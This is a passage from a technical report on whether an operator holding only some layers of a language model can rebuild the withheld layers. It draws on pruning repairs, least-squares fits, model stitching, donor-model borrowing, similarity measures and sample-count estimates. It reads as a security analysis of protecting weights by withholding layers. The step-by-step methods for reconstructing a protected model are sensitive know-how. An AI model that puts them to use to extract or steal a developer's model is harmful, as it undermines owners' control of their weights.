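| Multiple-choice average | 69.3 | 69.8 | 64.3 |
| Written-answer average | 22.3 | 13.2 | 0.8 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 48.4 | 36.2 | 0.0 |

With the feed-forward layers removed, the model lost five points on multiple-choice tests and almost all its ability to write answers. It may still have the knowledge it fails to write out. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) looked at questions that, before pruning, a model could answer both in its own words and by choosing from a list. After pruning, the model often failed to write the answer but still picked it from the list.

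The damage also depends on the task. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) found that removing certain single layers sharply reduced performance in maths and coding, while summarisation stayed largely stable. The layers responsible varied between models and tasks. An owner could test for these layers before deciding which to withhold, although a layer that is harmful to delete isn't always hard to imitate.

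### When perplexity and accuracy disagree

The matrix repairs from Yun and colleagues show that a single score can be misleading. They used three methods to choose which seven of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers to remove, then repaired each resulting model with least-squares matrices. Shortened LLaMA removes the layers whose individual removal raises perplexity least. ShortGPT removes the layers whose input and output states are most similar, and LLM-Streamline applies a similar test to a run of consecutive layers.

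| Method of choosing layers | Perplexity, unrepaired | Accuracy, unrepaired | Perplexity, repaired | Accuracy, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortened LLaMA | 18.60 | 49.67 | 14.77 | 53.55 |
| ShortGPT | 67.21 | 57.10 | 20.82 | 60.45 |
| LLM-Streamline | 2,398 | 42.60 | 27.81 | 60.01 |

The repaired Shortened LLaMA model has by far the lowest perplexity, at 14.77 against 27.81 for LLM-Streamline, but it also has the lowest accuracy, at 53.55 against 60.01. Even the unrepaired ShortGPT model, with a perplexity of 67.21, is more accurate.

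This is partly because the models are missing different layers, and Shortened LLaMA removes layers chosen to keep perplexity low. But perplexity and accuracy can also disagree when the same layers are missing. When Yun and colleagues repaired the Shortened LLaMA model with a version of LinearPatch that only rescales each coordinate, perplexity improved from 18.60 to 16.77 while accuracy fell from 49.67 to 41.38. Shopkhoev and colleagues also found a trade-off between the two measures when they varied a penalty on the fitted matrix.

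Many of the tokens used to calculate perplexity are predictable from grammar or common phrases, so a model can get better at predicting ordinary prose while getting worse at telling a right answer from a wrong one. An operator would choose the Shortened LLaMA model based on perplexity alone, but ShortGPT based on accuracy alone. Neither test measures whether the model can still write a working program.

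### Training through the surviving layers

After the local fit, the operator can switch to *task-loss matching*, which trains the replacement so that the whole model performs well, even if the replacement's output differs from the recorded hidden states. They feed the recorded $X_\text{pre}$ into the replacement, run its output through the surviving layers after the gap, and measure the loss on the final prediction. They then backpropagate that loss and update only the replacement's weights. This requires the weights of all the layers after the gap, so someone who only relays hidden states can't do it alone.

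There are two natural losses for a text with tokens $x_1, x_2, \dots$:

$$\mathcal{L}_\text{text} = -\log \hat p(x_{t+1}), \qquad \mathcal{L}_\text{KL} = \sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{\hat p(v)}$$

Here $p$ is the original model's probability for each possible next token $v$, and $\hat p$ is the repaired model's. The first loss measures how well the repaired model predicts the actual text, and the second measures how closely it matches the original model's predictions.

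When Yun and colleagues trained their least-squares matrix further, they used the second loss, restricted to the original's 100 highest-scoring tokens. They also gave LinearPatch the same training, again with seven layers removed:

| Model | Starting matrix | Perplexity, local fit | Perplexity, after KL training | Accuracy, local fit | Accuracy, after KL training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Least squares | 27.81 | 17.08 | 60.01 | 61.79 |
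| Llama-3.1-8B | LinearPatch | 66.06 | 22.97 | 53.27 | 60.75 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Least squares | 47.78 | 27.28 | 57.80 | 60.44 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | LinearPatch | 330.27 | 39.50 | 53.59 | 59.64 |

After training on the whole model's predictions, replacements that started from a poor local fit were nearly as accurate as those that started from a good one. The better starting point still gave clearly lower perplexity after one pass over the data. This kind of training should help most when the replacement is too small to copy the block, because it prioritizes correcting the errors that most affect the final predictions. *Changing Base Without Losing Pace* (2025) uses the same two stages to replace 66 linear layers in a small language model, and credits next-token training with making smaller replacements good enough.

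The extra training stage may not be worthwhile when the replacement has more capacity to fit the original. In the most direct comparison, Wagner and colleagues set half of the weights inside each layer to zero, then trained the remaining weights either one layer at a time to match the original model's hidden states, or across the whole model to predict text.

| Model | Training | Samples | Perplexity | Accuracy | Time |
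|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | Local | 2,048 | 7.68 | 58.22 | 1.4 hours |
| LLaMA-3-8B | Whole model | 131,072 | 7.70 | 58.13 | 19 hours |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | Local | 2,048 | 8.93 | 64.16 | 1.5 hours |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | Whole model | 131,072 | 8.89 | 64.02 | 196 hours |

The results were practically the same, but whole-model training used 64 times as many samples. In these two cases, it adjusted the weights only through small add-on matrices, which may have limited its results. On the smaller OPT-1.3B, Wagner and colleagues trained all the remaining weights on about 131,000 samples and reached a perplexity of 15.85, while local training reached 15.60 with 1,024 samples.

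They also varied how many layers they trained together, from half a layer to a quarter of the model, which is eight layers in LLaMA-3-8B. Final quality barely changed. This weakens the case that an owner can protect a model just by withholding a long run of layers, since eight layers recovered even though the only training target was the output of the last one. But those layers started with half of their original weights. An operator who starts from random weights could find a long run much harder to reconstruct than a short one.

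Whole-model training can also overfit. *BRECQ* used 1,024 images to compare fitting single layers, blocks, longer stages and the entire network, and the whole-network fit overfitted. The risk is greater for an operator with few recordings and a large replacement, because the weights can fit quirks of those texts. *Thinking at the Right Size* takes steps a quarter as large in its next-token stage as in its local stage, which should limit how far the replacement drifts from the original fit.

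Even without overfitting, training on text can make the repaired model behave differently from the original. If the original is a chat assistant and the operator trains the replacement to predict web pages, the repaired model may become better at continuing web pages and worse at following instructions. Training the replacement to match the original's probabilities avoids much of this, but only on the kinds of text in the training set. The repaired model also doesn't learn to handle its own mistakes, because the training texts don't contain them. An operator who still has access to the network could have the repaired model generate text, send that text through the real withheld block, and train on the original's predictions.

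## What model stitching and similarity measures show

An operator who lacks the data or compute to train a good replacement block might try to borrow one from another model. Research on *model stitching*, which joins parts of separately trained networks, offers some support for this, because networks that have learned the same task often fit together with little loss of accuracy. But in nearly all of these experiments, the two parts together contain every stage of the computation, whereas the operator is missing several stages that a simple join can't supply.

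### Joining two trained networks

Stitching takes two trained networks, A and B, and cuts each in two. Let $R_A(x)$ be the activations that A's lower layers produce for an input $x$, and let $T_B$ be everything B's upper layers do to turn activations into an answer. The stitched network is

$$F(x) = T_B\big(S(R_A(x))\big)$$

$S$ is the *stitching layer*, a small trainable map, and the weights on both sides of it stay frozen. It is usually affine, meaning it multiplies its input by a matrix and adds a constant vector. In a transformer, the same map applies to every token.

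The map has to be simple, because a powerful one could learn the task by itself and succeed whatever A's layers had learned. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, checked for this by stitching the lower layers of an untrained network to a trained one. The stitched network performed poorly, especially when the untrained part was large, so their stitching layers could not learn the task by themselves. Their *stitching penalty* is the error of the stitched network minus the error of B, so it is negative if A's lower layers are better than the ones they replace.

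The method began with Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*. They kept the upper part of AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, and replaced its lower layers with those of three other networks. One had trained on the same collection of images as AlexNet, one on photographs of places, and one on a mixture of the two. AlexNet alone misclassifies 43% of test images. The table gives the error of each combination in percent:

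| Convolutional layers replaced | Same images | Places | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 | 43 | 43 |
| 2 | 46 | 47 | 46 |
| 3 | 46 | 50 | 47 |
| 4 | 46 | 54 | 49 |
| 5 | 50 | 65 | 52 |

Without a stitching layer, the error was above 99% because the networks used different coordinates. With a stitching layer, the early layers were interchangeable whatever the networks had trained on, but the later layers fitted well only if the training images were similar.

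Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, stitched together pairs of networks that had the same design but different random starting weights. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, stitched ResNet-20 networks were almost as accurate as the originals for most choices of layer. Joining the networks after the first layer gave the worst result, but the stitched network still kept 80% of the original accuracy. Stitching worked better with wider networks.

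Bansal and colleagues repeated this with several designs, including a vision transformer, and found penalties of up to 3 percentage points. They also joined a network trained on labelled images to networks that had learned their features without labels, and found penalties of up to 5 points.

Their experiments with networks of unequal quality are more useful here. They took the upper layers of a network trained on 10,000 images and attached lower layers from networks trained on 5,000 or 25,000. The lower layers trained on 25,000 images improved the result, while those trained on 5,000 made it worse, and the damage grew quickly when the join was in the middle of the network. The middle layers seemed to need the most data.

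To test this, Bansal and colleagues trained the first three and last three layers, about half of the network, on only 5,000 images. They then froze those layers and trained the middle on the full dataset. The final network's accuracy was within 2% of the original's. This setup is close to the operator's situation, where the outer layers are fixed and the middle is missing, and it shows that a middle section can learn to work between frozen layers. But the middle was trained on the full set of labelled images, so the experiment gives no evidence that filling a gap takes less data than training the original network.

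### Two ways to train the join

*Direct matching* chooses the stitching layer whose output is closest to B's own activations for the same inputs:

$$\min_S \sum_x \big\lVert S(R_A(x)) - R_B(x) \big\rVert^2$$

Task-loss matching instead chooses the stitching layer that gives the best final answers:

$$\min_S \sum_x \mathcal{L}\Big(T_B\big(S(R_A(x))\big),\, y\Big)$$

Here $y$ is the correct answer, or the answer B would have produced. Layer-wise regression is a form of direct matching in which the target is the withheld block's own output.

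Task-loss matching usually gives a better-performing network than direct matching. When Csiszárik and colleagues compared the two on the same pairs of networks, direct matching did clearly worse. It failed completely at several layers but worked fairly well at many others. The best approach was to start with direct matching, which can be calculated from a formula, and continue with task-loss matching. Training that started from random values sometimes got stuck on a poor solution.

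The second stage improved the stitched network's answers but moved the network's activations further from B's. Lenc and Vedaldi had seen a similar conflict when they trained maps to undo the effect of turning an image upside down. From the third layer on, maps trained on the task misclassified fewer images than maps trained to match activations, but their outputs were further from the correct activations.

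A compromise is to match activations at the end of the network instead of at the join. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026) compares the two methods on SigLIP and DINOv2, two large vision models. Matching at the join left a relatively large difference in the final activations, and matching the final activations made that difference much smaller. An operator who holds all the layers after the gap could also match the final activations.

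The poor results for direct matching are less worrying for an operator than they look. There may be no affine map that turns one network's activations into those of a separately trained network, but a full-size replacement block can in principle match the withheld block exactly.

### Joins that work for the wrong reason

High accuracy after stitching doesn't prove that the two networks represent things in the same way. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) trained 16 small ResNets with different numbers of layers and tried every ordered pair, joining every block of one network to every block of the other. A late layer of one network worked well with almost any earlier layer of the other, often with accuracy near 90%, about the same as the intact networks. They had expected good results only where the two blocks were at a similar depth.

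They offer two explanations. The networks might keep more detail about the image in their late layers than researchers usually assume, or the stitching layer might produce activations quite unlike those B normally receives, which happen to lead to the right answer. Hernandez and colleagues favoured the second explanation and tested it by comparing the activations, but the differences were too small and inconsistent to show which explanation was right.

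The direction of these joins matters a great deal for an operator. Feeding the output of A's sixth block into B after its second block means that the image passes through some stages twice. An operator with layers 10 to 17 withheld instead needs a join from an early layer to a late one, because the output of layer 9 has to become a suitable input for layer 18. Joins in that direction did not reach high accuracy in the experiments by Hernandez and colleagues.

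Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, found much stronger evidence that stitching layers can produce unnatural activations. For each layer, they trained a detector to distinguish the network's normal activations from those caused by unrelated images, then applied it to the output of stitching layers. After task-loss matching, the detector could often separate the stitched activations from normal ones almost perfectly, even when the stitched network classified images well. After direct matching, the stitched activations looked normal when the join worked well.

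For example, suppose B's upper layers output "cat" when the first of two activations is positive, and B's normal activations are (1, 5) for cats and (−1, 5) for dogs. A stitching layer that outputs (100, 0) for cats and (−100, 0) for dogs would always lead to the right answer, though no picture would produce those activations in B. The stitched network would fail at a task that depended on the second activation.

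Balogh and Jelasity also stitched networks to themselves. When a layer is stitched to itself, the perfect stitching layer changes nothing, and training started from that solution. In some layers, task-loss matching still moved away from it and ended with unnatural activations.

The same drift could occur when an operator fits a replacement block to the recorded hidden states and then trains it on the model's predictions. These experiments used ten-class image classifiers, where many different activations lead to the same label. A language model has to get the probabilities of tens of thousands of tokens roughly right at every position, which presumably leaves less room for drift. The operator can detect drift by measuring whether the error in $X_\text{post}$ rises during the second stage, and can limit it by keeping a term in the loss that matches the hidden states directly.

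### Stitching language models

There is less evidence for language models, and it is newer. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) fits affine maps between the hidden states of models from the same family, trained on the same data. Each map connects the lower layers of one model to the upper layers of another, usually near the middle of each. Even when the join uses the pair of layers whose activations correlate best, the stitched model performs worse than the model that supplies the upper layers. The paper attributes this to differences in how the two models use their hidden states.

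*KLAS* (2026) joins early layers of Llama 3.2 1B to later layers of Llama 3.2 3B and compares two ways of choosing where to join them. One goes by layer number. The other attaches a simple predictor to each layer and looks for a pair of layers whose next-token predictions are similar. The table shows how closely the models' answers to a set of trivia-like questions overlapped with reference answers, counting single words (ROUGE-1) and pairs of words (ROUGE-2):

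| Choice of join | Parameters | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By layer number | 1.6 billion | 0.576 | 0.304 |
| By similar predictions | 1.4 billion | 0.593 | 0.337 |
| By layer number | 2.7 billion | 0.631 | 0.353 |
| By similar predictions | 2.6 billion | 0.645 | 0.379 |

Choosing the join by similarity helps a little. All four models are stitched, so the comparison does not show how much stitching reduces quality. Word overlap can also overstate quality, because an answer can share many words with the correct one and still be wrong.

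Other methods connect whole models. *NinaXander* (2026), a paper on combining frozen language models of different designs, describes one called the Bicameral Model, in which two models exchange converted hidden states while each runs all of its own layers. Because each model needs all of its layers, this method does not help someone who is missing eight of them.

### Measuring similarity without a join

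Researchers can also compare two networks without passing activations from one to the other. They feed both networks the same inputs, record the activations in tables $A$ and $B$ with one row per token, and subtract each column's average. A similarity measure then reduces the two tables to one number.

*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) asks whether the two networks agree about which tokens are alike. If "cat" and "dog" have similar hidden states in one network, they should in the other. Its most common form is

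$$\text{CKA}(A, B) = \frac{\lVert B^\top A \rVert_F^2}{\lVert A^\top A \rVert_F \, \lVert B^\top B \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1.

*Procrustes distance* measures how far apart the tables remain after the best possible rotation or reflection $Q$:

$$\rho^2(A, B) = \min_Q \lVert A - BQ \rVert_F^2$$

A distance of 0 means that a rotation or reflection turns one table exactly into the other. Both measures ignore changes that would stop the surviving layers from working:

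| Change to every hidden state | CKA | Procrustes distance |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating, reflecting or reordering the coordinates | Ignores it | Ignores it |
| Adding the same vector | Ignores it | Ignores it |
| Multiplying by the same positive number | Ignores it | Counts it |
| Stretching some coordinates more than others | Counts it | Counts it |

Suppose the states leaving the withheld block for four noun tokens are (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1), and that the next layer treats a noun as plural if the second number is positive and singular if it is negative. If a replacement block gets all the signs wrong, it outputs (−10, −1), (−10, 1), (10, −1) and (10, 1). CKA is 1 and the Procrustes distance is 0, but the next layer misclassifies all four nouns. A stitching layer could fix this by reversing the signs.

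A worse replacement might get the first number right every time and always output 0 for the second. Then

$$A^\top A = \begin{pmatrix} 400 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B^\top A = B^\top B = \begin{pmatrix} 400 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{CKA} = \frac{400^2}{400.02 \times 400} \approx 0.99995$$

The score is almost perfect because the first number varies much more than the second. But the replacement gives (10, 0) for both a singular and a plural noun, so no stitching layer can separate them.

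Low similarity can be misleading too. Csiszárik and colleagues stitched a network to itself and trained the stitching layer to lower CKA while keeping the answers correct. CKA fell below 0.7 with essentially no loss of accuracy, whereas it averaged 0.92 for successful joins between separately trained ResNets. Bansal and colleagues explain such cases by noting that adding a thousand random numbers to every activation would lower CKA, but a stitching layer could discard them.

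An operator who wants to borrow layers also needs to know which ones correspond to the missing block. Balogh and Jelasity tested whether each measure could pick out the same layer in a network as its own closest match, and whether it could find the corresponding layer in a separately trained copy. The table gives the percentage of layers identified correctly:

| Measure | Same ResNet | Same transformer | Different ResNets | Different transformers |
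|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 100 | 100 | 96 | 35 |
| Procrustes distance | 100 | 100 | 19 | 18 |
| Direct matching, by distance | 100 | 100 | 93 | 25 |
| Direct matching, by accuracy | 100 | 100 | 66 | 12 |
| Task-loss matching, by accuracy | 64 | 24 | 35 | 10 |
| Guessing | 12.5 | 8.3 | 12.5 | 8.3 |

Task-loss matching often rated a different layer as more similar to a given layer than that layer was to itself. None of the measures was reliable across different transformers, the design nearly all language models use. The transformers tested were very small vision models, so large language models might behave differently. Neighbouring transformer layers may also be so alike that choosing the wrong one does little harm.

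### Scores from too few samples

Similarity scores computed from too few inputs usually make networks look more alike than they are. Procrustes distance uses the rotation that best aligns the two networks' activations, and with few samples that rotation can align them partly by coincidence.

Pospisil, Larsen and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples*, worked out how the error depends on the number of inputs $M$ and the number of values per activation, $d$. Their guarantee for the squared distance per coordinate shrinks roughly in proportion to $d/\sqrt{M}$. They also constructed a bad case in which the estimate is too low by

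$$\frac{16}{3\pi}\sqrt{\frac{d}{M}} \approx 1.7\sqrt{\frac{d}{M}}$$

when the activations have a root-mean-square size of at most 1. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many inputs. Doubling the width of the network takes between two and four times as many, depending on which of the two results describes the network better.

For $d = 4{,}096$ and 409,600 independent inputs, the estimated squared distance in the bad case is too low by about 0.17, out of a maximum of 2. An operator can easily record that many tokens, but tokens from the same text are not independent, so the error could be larger. The problem is more serious in neuroscience, where measurements are noisy and scarce. With 400 images and 40 neurons from a mouse's visual cortex, Pospisil and colleagues got confidence intervals that covered almost the entire range of possible similarities.

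Some other measures are unaffected by any invertible linear change to the activations. Klabunde and colleagues report the criticism that, when there are more coordinates than inputs, these measures treat all full-rank representations as equivalent. This matters for wide models, because a comparison based on 2,048 tokens with 4,096 coordinates each would give almost any two models a perfect similarity score.

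Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, prove that no method of estimating CKA or squared Procrustes distance from samples can be right on average in all cases. They recommend a related distance when data are scarce. It compares the same patterns of similarity between inputs as CKA, but takes the difference between them instead of a ratio. Its square does have an unbiased estimator, and with $N_X$ and $N_Y$ neurons sampled from the two networks, the variance is at most

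$$C\big(\text{CKD}^2\,\varepsilon + \varepsilon^2\big), \qquad \varepsilon = \frac{1}{M} + \frac{1}{N_X} + \frac{1}{N_Y}$$

Here CKD is the true distance and $C$ is a constant that depends on how extreme the activations are. The rate doesn't get worse as the inputs become more complex, so a moderate number of samples can be enough even for natural images.

This does not mean that a moderate number of samples is enough to copy a block. The distance is a single number, while a block is a function. Xiong and colleagues make the contrast themselves with the standard rate for learning how one neuron responds to its inputs, if nothing is known about it except that it is smooth:

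$$\text{error} \propto M^{-2\beta/(2\beta + D)}$$

$D$ is the number of dimensions in which the inputs vary, and $\beta$ measures smoothness. With $\beta = 2$ and $D = 20$, the exponent is $-1/6$, so halving the error takes 64 times as many samples. Transformer layers have a known design, which should make them much easier to learn than this rate implies. Still, an operator could have enough data to measure how similar two blocks are but far too little to reproduce either.

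### Borrowing a block from a donor model

The case for borrowing a block goes as follows:

1. Good networks learn similar representations.
2. A simple map can join similar representations.
3. A block from another good model can therefore fill the gap at little cost.

Bansal and colleagues call the claim that good networks learn similar representations the "Anna Karenina" scenario, after Tolstoy's line that all happy families are alike. In *Latent Communication in Artificial Neural Networks*, Moschella (2024) defends a broader version, that one can translate between networks with different designs and even different kinds of data, such as images and their captions, as long as the content is the same.

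The claim is most convincing for early layers. Bansal and colleagues trained networks on deliberately poor labels, such as "animal" or "object" instead of the ten original classes, and the first half of the layers worked as well as those of a normal network, but the later layers did not. Lenc and Vedaldi found the same pattern with photographs of places. However, part of the evidence for the claim is the accuracy of stitched networks, and Balogh and Jelasity showed that this accuracy can come from unnatural activations. Successful task-loss matching is therefore weak support for the claim, though the claim may be true.

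Similar representations also can't always be joined by a simple map. If CKA is exactly 1, then a rotation or reflection, a rescaling and a shift will turn one set of activations into the other. At 0.99995, as in the noun example, the one detail that matters may already be lost. The affine maps between language models of the same family did not recover full performance, even though those models had trained on the same data.

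Suppose both claims hold well enough. An operator could then borrow a block in three steps:

1. Run known text through both the pipeline and a public donor model, and record the hidden states before and after the missing block and before and after the corresponding block of the donor.
2. Fit one matrix that turns the pipeline's entering states into the donor's entering states.
3. Run the result through the donor's block, and fit a second matrix that turns its output into the recorded $X_\text{post}$.

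$$\hat g(X_\text{pre}) = S_\text{out}\Big(g_\text{donor}\big(S_\text{in}(X_\text{pre})\big)\Big)$$

This is direct matching at both ends, and least squares gives both matrices without gradient descent. For two models with $d = 4{,}096$, the matrices have about 34 million entries in total, while a single layer of Llama-3.1-8B has over 200 million weights. The models also have to split text into the same tokens, or the recorded states won't line up.

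This method needs two joins instead of the usual one, so the donor's block receives slightly wrong inputs and the surviving layers receive a slightly wrong translation of its outputs. Good accuracy alone does not show that the donor's layers contribute anything, because $S_\text{in}$ and $S_\text{out}$ could do everything the plain matrix does even with nothing between them. The operator should therefore also compare the result with the plain matrix fitted across the gap.

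If the joins work, the missing computation comes from the donor network, which its developers still had to pay to train. When Bansal and colleagues join two networks halfway up, both halves have already learned their part of the task. A 32-layer model with eight layers withheld has only 24 trained layers, and a stitching layer adds just one matrix. The closest stitching experiments to this case join an early layer to a late one, and pruning experiments that bridge a gap with a single matrix test the same thing in language models. Both are better guides to the operator's prospects than the small penalties for joining two complete halves.

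The quality of the donor also limits the benefit. Stealing is worthwhile only if the target is better than the public model, since the operator could otherwise just use the public model. The borrowed block therefore comes from a worse model. In the experiments with unequal networks, layers from a network trained on less data reduced accuracy, most of all in the middle, and layers from a narrower network failed to improve a wider one. The hybrid could still beat the donor, since most of its layers would come from the better model, but it would probably fall short of the target.

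If the target is a fine-tuned version of an open model, the operator could try inserting the open model's layers without a stitching layer. *On the Power of Context-Enhanced Learning in LLMs* (2025) defines this kind of swap, which replaces all layers from $L_\text{start}$ to $L_\text{end}$ in one model with the same-numbered layers of another.

Layers borrowed from any other donor are probably more useful as starting weights than as a finished replacement. The operator could fit the two matrices first and then train the donor's layers to match $X_\text{post}$. This should need less training than starting from random weights if the donor's layers already do something similar to the missing ones, but how much less would depend on the two models.

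## How many samples a reconstruction needs

Tens of thousands of tokens are enough for an operator to fit a matrix that maps the activations before a gap to those after it, and more add little. Nobody has measured how many tokens it takes to train a full-size replacement for several withheld layers. Matching the number of equations to the number of weights gives about 53,000 tokens per layer for Llama-3.1-8B, but the real number could be far higher because ordinary text seldom triggers some of a layer's behaviors.

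### Three sources of error

Let $R(h)$ be the average squared error of a replacement $h$ on new traffic. Let $h^*$ be the best replacement that the chosen design can represent, $\hat h_n$ the best fit to $n$ recorded tokens, and $\tilde h$ the replacement that training actually finds. Then

$$R(\tilde h) = \underbrace{R(h^*)}_{\text{design error}} + \underbrace{R(\hat h_n) - R(h^*)}_{\text{data error}} + \underbrace{R(\tilde h) - R(\hat h_n)}_{\text{training error}}$$

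Only the data error reliably shrinks as the operator records more tokens of the same kind. The design error doesn't depend on $n$; for instance, a matrix can't represent a neuron that switches on and off, however many tokens the operator records. Training error arises when gradient descent stops too early or settles on a poor solution, and longer or better training reduces it.

For a matrix, the training error is close to zero because a formula gives the best fit directly. The data error has a textbook approximation, which assumes that the tokens are independent, that the hidden states follow a bell curve, and that the part the matrix can't fit behaves like random noise:

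$$R(\hat h_n) \approx R(h^*)\left(1 + \frac{d}{n - d - 1}\right)$$

With $d = 4{,}096$, the data error is 14% of the design error at 32,768 tokens, 7% at 65,536 and 1.6% at 262,144. Increasing the sample from 32,768 to 262,144 tokens would cut the total squared error by 11%, and unlimited text would cut it by less than 2% more. This fits the results of Yun and colleagues, whose accuracy rose by less than a point over the same range because their matrix had nearly reached its design error.

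Other simple repairs also improve little beyond a small number of samples. Chen et al. varied the sample for LinearPatch from 64 to 512 texts, and perplexity on WikiText-2 stayed between 18.60 and 18.61. LinearPatch needs little data because it estimates only one scale per coordinate. *SHIFT-LLM* (2026) fits a matrix and a constant vector to repair a pruned Qwen2-1.5B, and using more than 256 samples helped only slightly.

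*SHIFT-LLM* also shows that two fits with the same design error can perform very differently. One predicted the full hidden state leaving the missing layers, and the other predicted only the update. Both can represent the same maps, but the first scored 36.96 and the second 46.85, compared with 45.78 with no repair. The difference must therefore come from the data or the fitting. A likely cause is a penalty on large weights, which would pull the first fit towards erasing the hidden state and the second towards leaving it unchanged.

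To find out which error dominates, an operator can leave some texts out of the fit. If the error is much larger on the texts left out than on the texts used, more recordings should help. If it is high on both, the operator needs a larger replacement or more training. When LLM-Streamline trained a transformer layer on Llama-2-7B, the error was still falling after 20 passes over the data, so at least some of it was training error.

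### Counting equations

Each boundary pair gives the operator $d$ equations, one for each number in the leaving hidden state. Dividing the number of unknown weights by $d$ gives the fewest tokens that could pin them all down. One layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 218.1 million weights, so

$$\frac{218{,}100{,}000}{4{,}096} \approx 53{,}000 \text{ tokens}$$

Reconstructing one layer would take about 53,000 tokens, or 26 prompts of 2,048 tokens each, and eight layers would take about 426,000 tokens. These figures are calculated, and no experiment has tested them. For a single $d \times d$ matrix, the same calculation gives $d^2/d = d$ tokens, which is the rank condition for least squares.

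Some weights can change without affecting the output, so the operator doesn't have to determine them all. Together, the free choices in the value and output matrices, the feed-forward scaling and the normalisation reduce the number of tokens needed only slightly, by fewer than 40 per layer.

Having 53,000 tokens does not guarantee success. The equations are nonlinear, so they may have several solutions, and an operator may be unable to find any of them. Many of the equations are also redundant. Suppose a neuron's outgoing weights are (3, 1, 2) and, for one token, it adds (6, 2, 4) to the hidden state. An operator who knows the outgoing weights can divide any of the three numbers by the corresponding weight and get the same activation, 2, so the three numbers provide only one equation about the neuron's incoming weights.

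Abad, Carlet and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Probes*, make use of this overlap. They study ReLU networks and compare the slopes of the output on either side of the point where one neuron switches on. If $c$ describes the neuron's effect on the outputs and $r$ its sensitivity to the inputs, the difference between the two tables of slopes is

$$\Delta = c\,r^\top$$

Every nonzero row of $\Delta$ is a multiple of $r$, so an observer who sees the whole output vector gets many scaled copies of $r$. Combining them reduces rounding error without more queries, but reveals nothing about other neurons.

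Approximate reconstruction can also succeed with fewer samples than the count. With 32,768 tokens, Yun and colleagues' matrix restored two-thirds of the accuracy lost by removing seven layers, although the count for those layers is about 373,000. LLM-Streamline, by contrast, trained a single transformer layer on roughly 33 million tokens, about 620 times the count for one layer, and still fell short of the original.

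### Repetitive text and unused directions

Tokens from one text resemble each other, so they are worth less than the same number of independent tokens. Survey statisticians have a rule for this. If $n$ tokens come in texts of length $L$, and two tokens from the same text have an average correlation of $\rho$, the effective number is

$$n_\text{eff} = \frac{n}{1 + (L-1)\rho}$$

If tokens from the same text have a correlation of 0.01, a value chosen for illustration, then 65,536 tokens from 32 texts of 2,048 tokens each are equivalent to about 3,050 independent tokens. The same number of tokens from 512 texts of 128 tokens each is equivalent to about 28,900. The rule behind these figures applies to estimating an average, so it is only a rough guide to fitting a replacement block.

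If the operator records nothing longer than 128 tokens, the replacement is never trained to attend to a word 1,000 positions back. A good collection therefore contains many different texts, some of them long.

The hidden states also don't vary equally in all $d$ directions. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) measures this with the *effective rank*. It subtracts the average hidden state, finds the singular values $\sigma_i$, which give the spread in each independent direction, and computes

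$$p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad \text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big)$$

Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4. Singular values of 100, 1, 1 and 1 give about 1.2, even though the data spans four directions.

A low effective rank makes ordinary text easier to fit, because the operator can ignore directions that barely vary. The trouble starts when a different kind of text uses those directions. Suppose the entering states have variance $\lambda$ in some direction on the recorded text and variance $\mu$ on new text. For a matrix fitted by least squares, the data error from that direction is roughly

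$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n} \cdot \frac{\mu}{\lambda}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the part the matrix can't fit. On the same kind of text, $\mu = \lambda$ and the error is small. If computer code has 100 times the variance of prose in that direction, the error is 100 times larger. The operator could compensate with 100 times as much prose, but recording some code would be far cheaper.

Late layers may have simpler inputs than early ones. In preliminary measurements, *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) found that the intrinsic dimension of hidden states falls with depth. Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which a point can move while staying within the data. A coiled wire, for example, has an intrinsic dimension of 1 although it occupies three dimensions. A nonlinear replacement could take advantage of a low intrinsic dimension, but a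 matrix has to fit every direction the data occupies. *The Shape of Learning* (2023) found that anisotropy, the tendency of hidden states to concentrate in a few directions, peaked in the middle layers of GPT-style models. Neither paper tested how many tokens it would take to imitate each layer.

Only some directions matter on the output side as well. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) altered hidden states by equal amounts in different directions and measured the change in the model's predictions. At almost every layer, changes in the sensitive directions affected the predictions orders of magnitude more than changes in the others, and the effective number of sensitive directions was far below $d$. An operator can use this to identify which errors to avoid, but it doesn't reduce the number of tokens needed to fit a matrix, because each output number has its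 own $d$ coefficients and the operator estimates all of them from the same recordings.

### The wrong kind of text

A fit to the wrong text can be worse than no fit. *Efficient Large Language Model Inference with Neural Block Linearization* (2025) replaced eight attention layers of Llama-3.1-8B with linear maps, and compared this with simply deleting eight. The table gives perplexity when the researchers used either WikiText-2 or the C4 web collection to choose the layers and fit the maps:

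| Text used | Deleted, tested on WikiText-2 | Linear maps, tested on WikiText-2 | Deleted, tested on C4 | Linear maps, tested on C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 | 7.39 | 7.18 | 11.40 | 12.22 |
| C4 | 7.48 | 9.57 | 11.35 | 11.37 |

The maps beat deletion only when the researchers both fitted and tested them on WikiText-2. Maps fitted on the other collection did worse than deletion, even though both collections are mostly English prose. Prose and code presumably differ much more than these two collections do.

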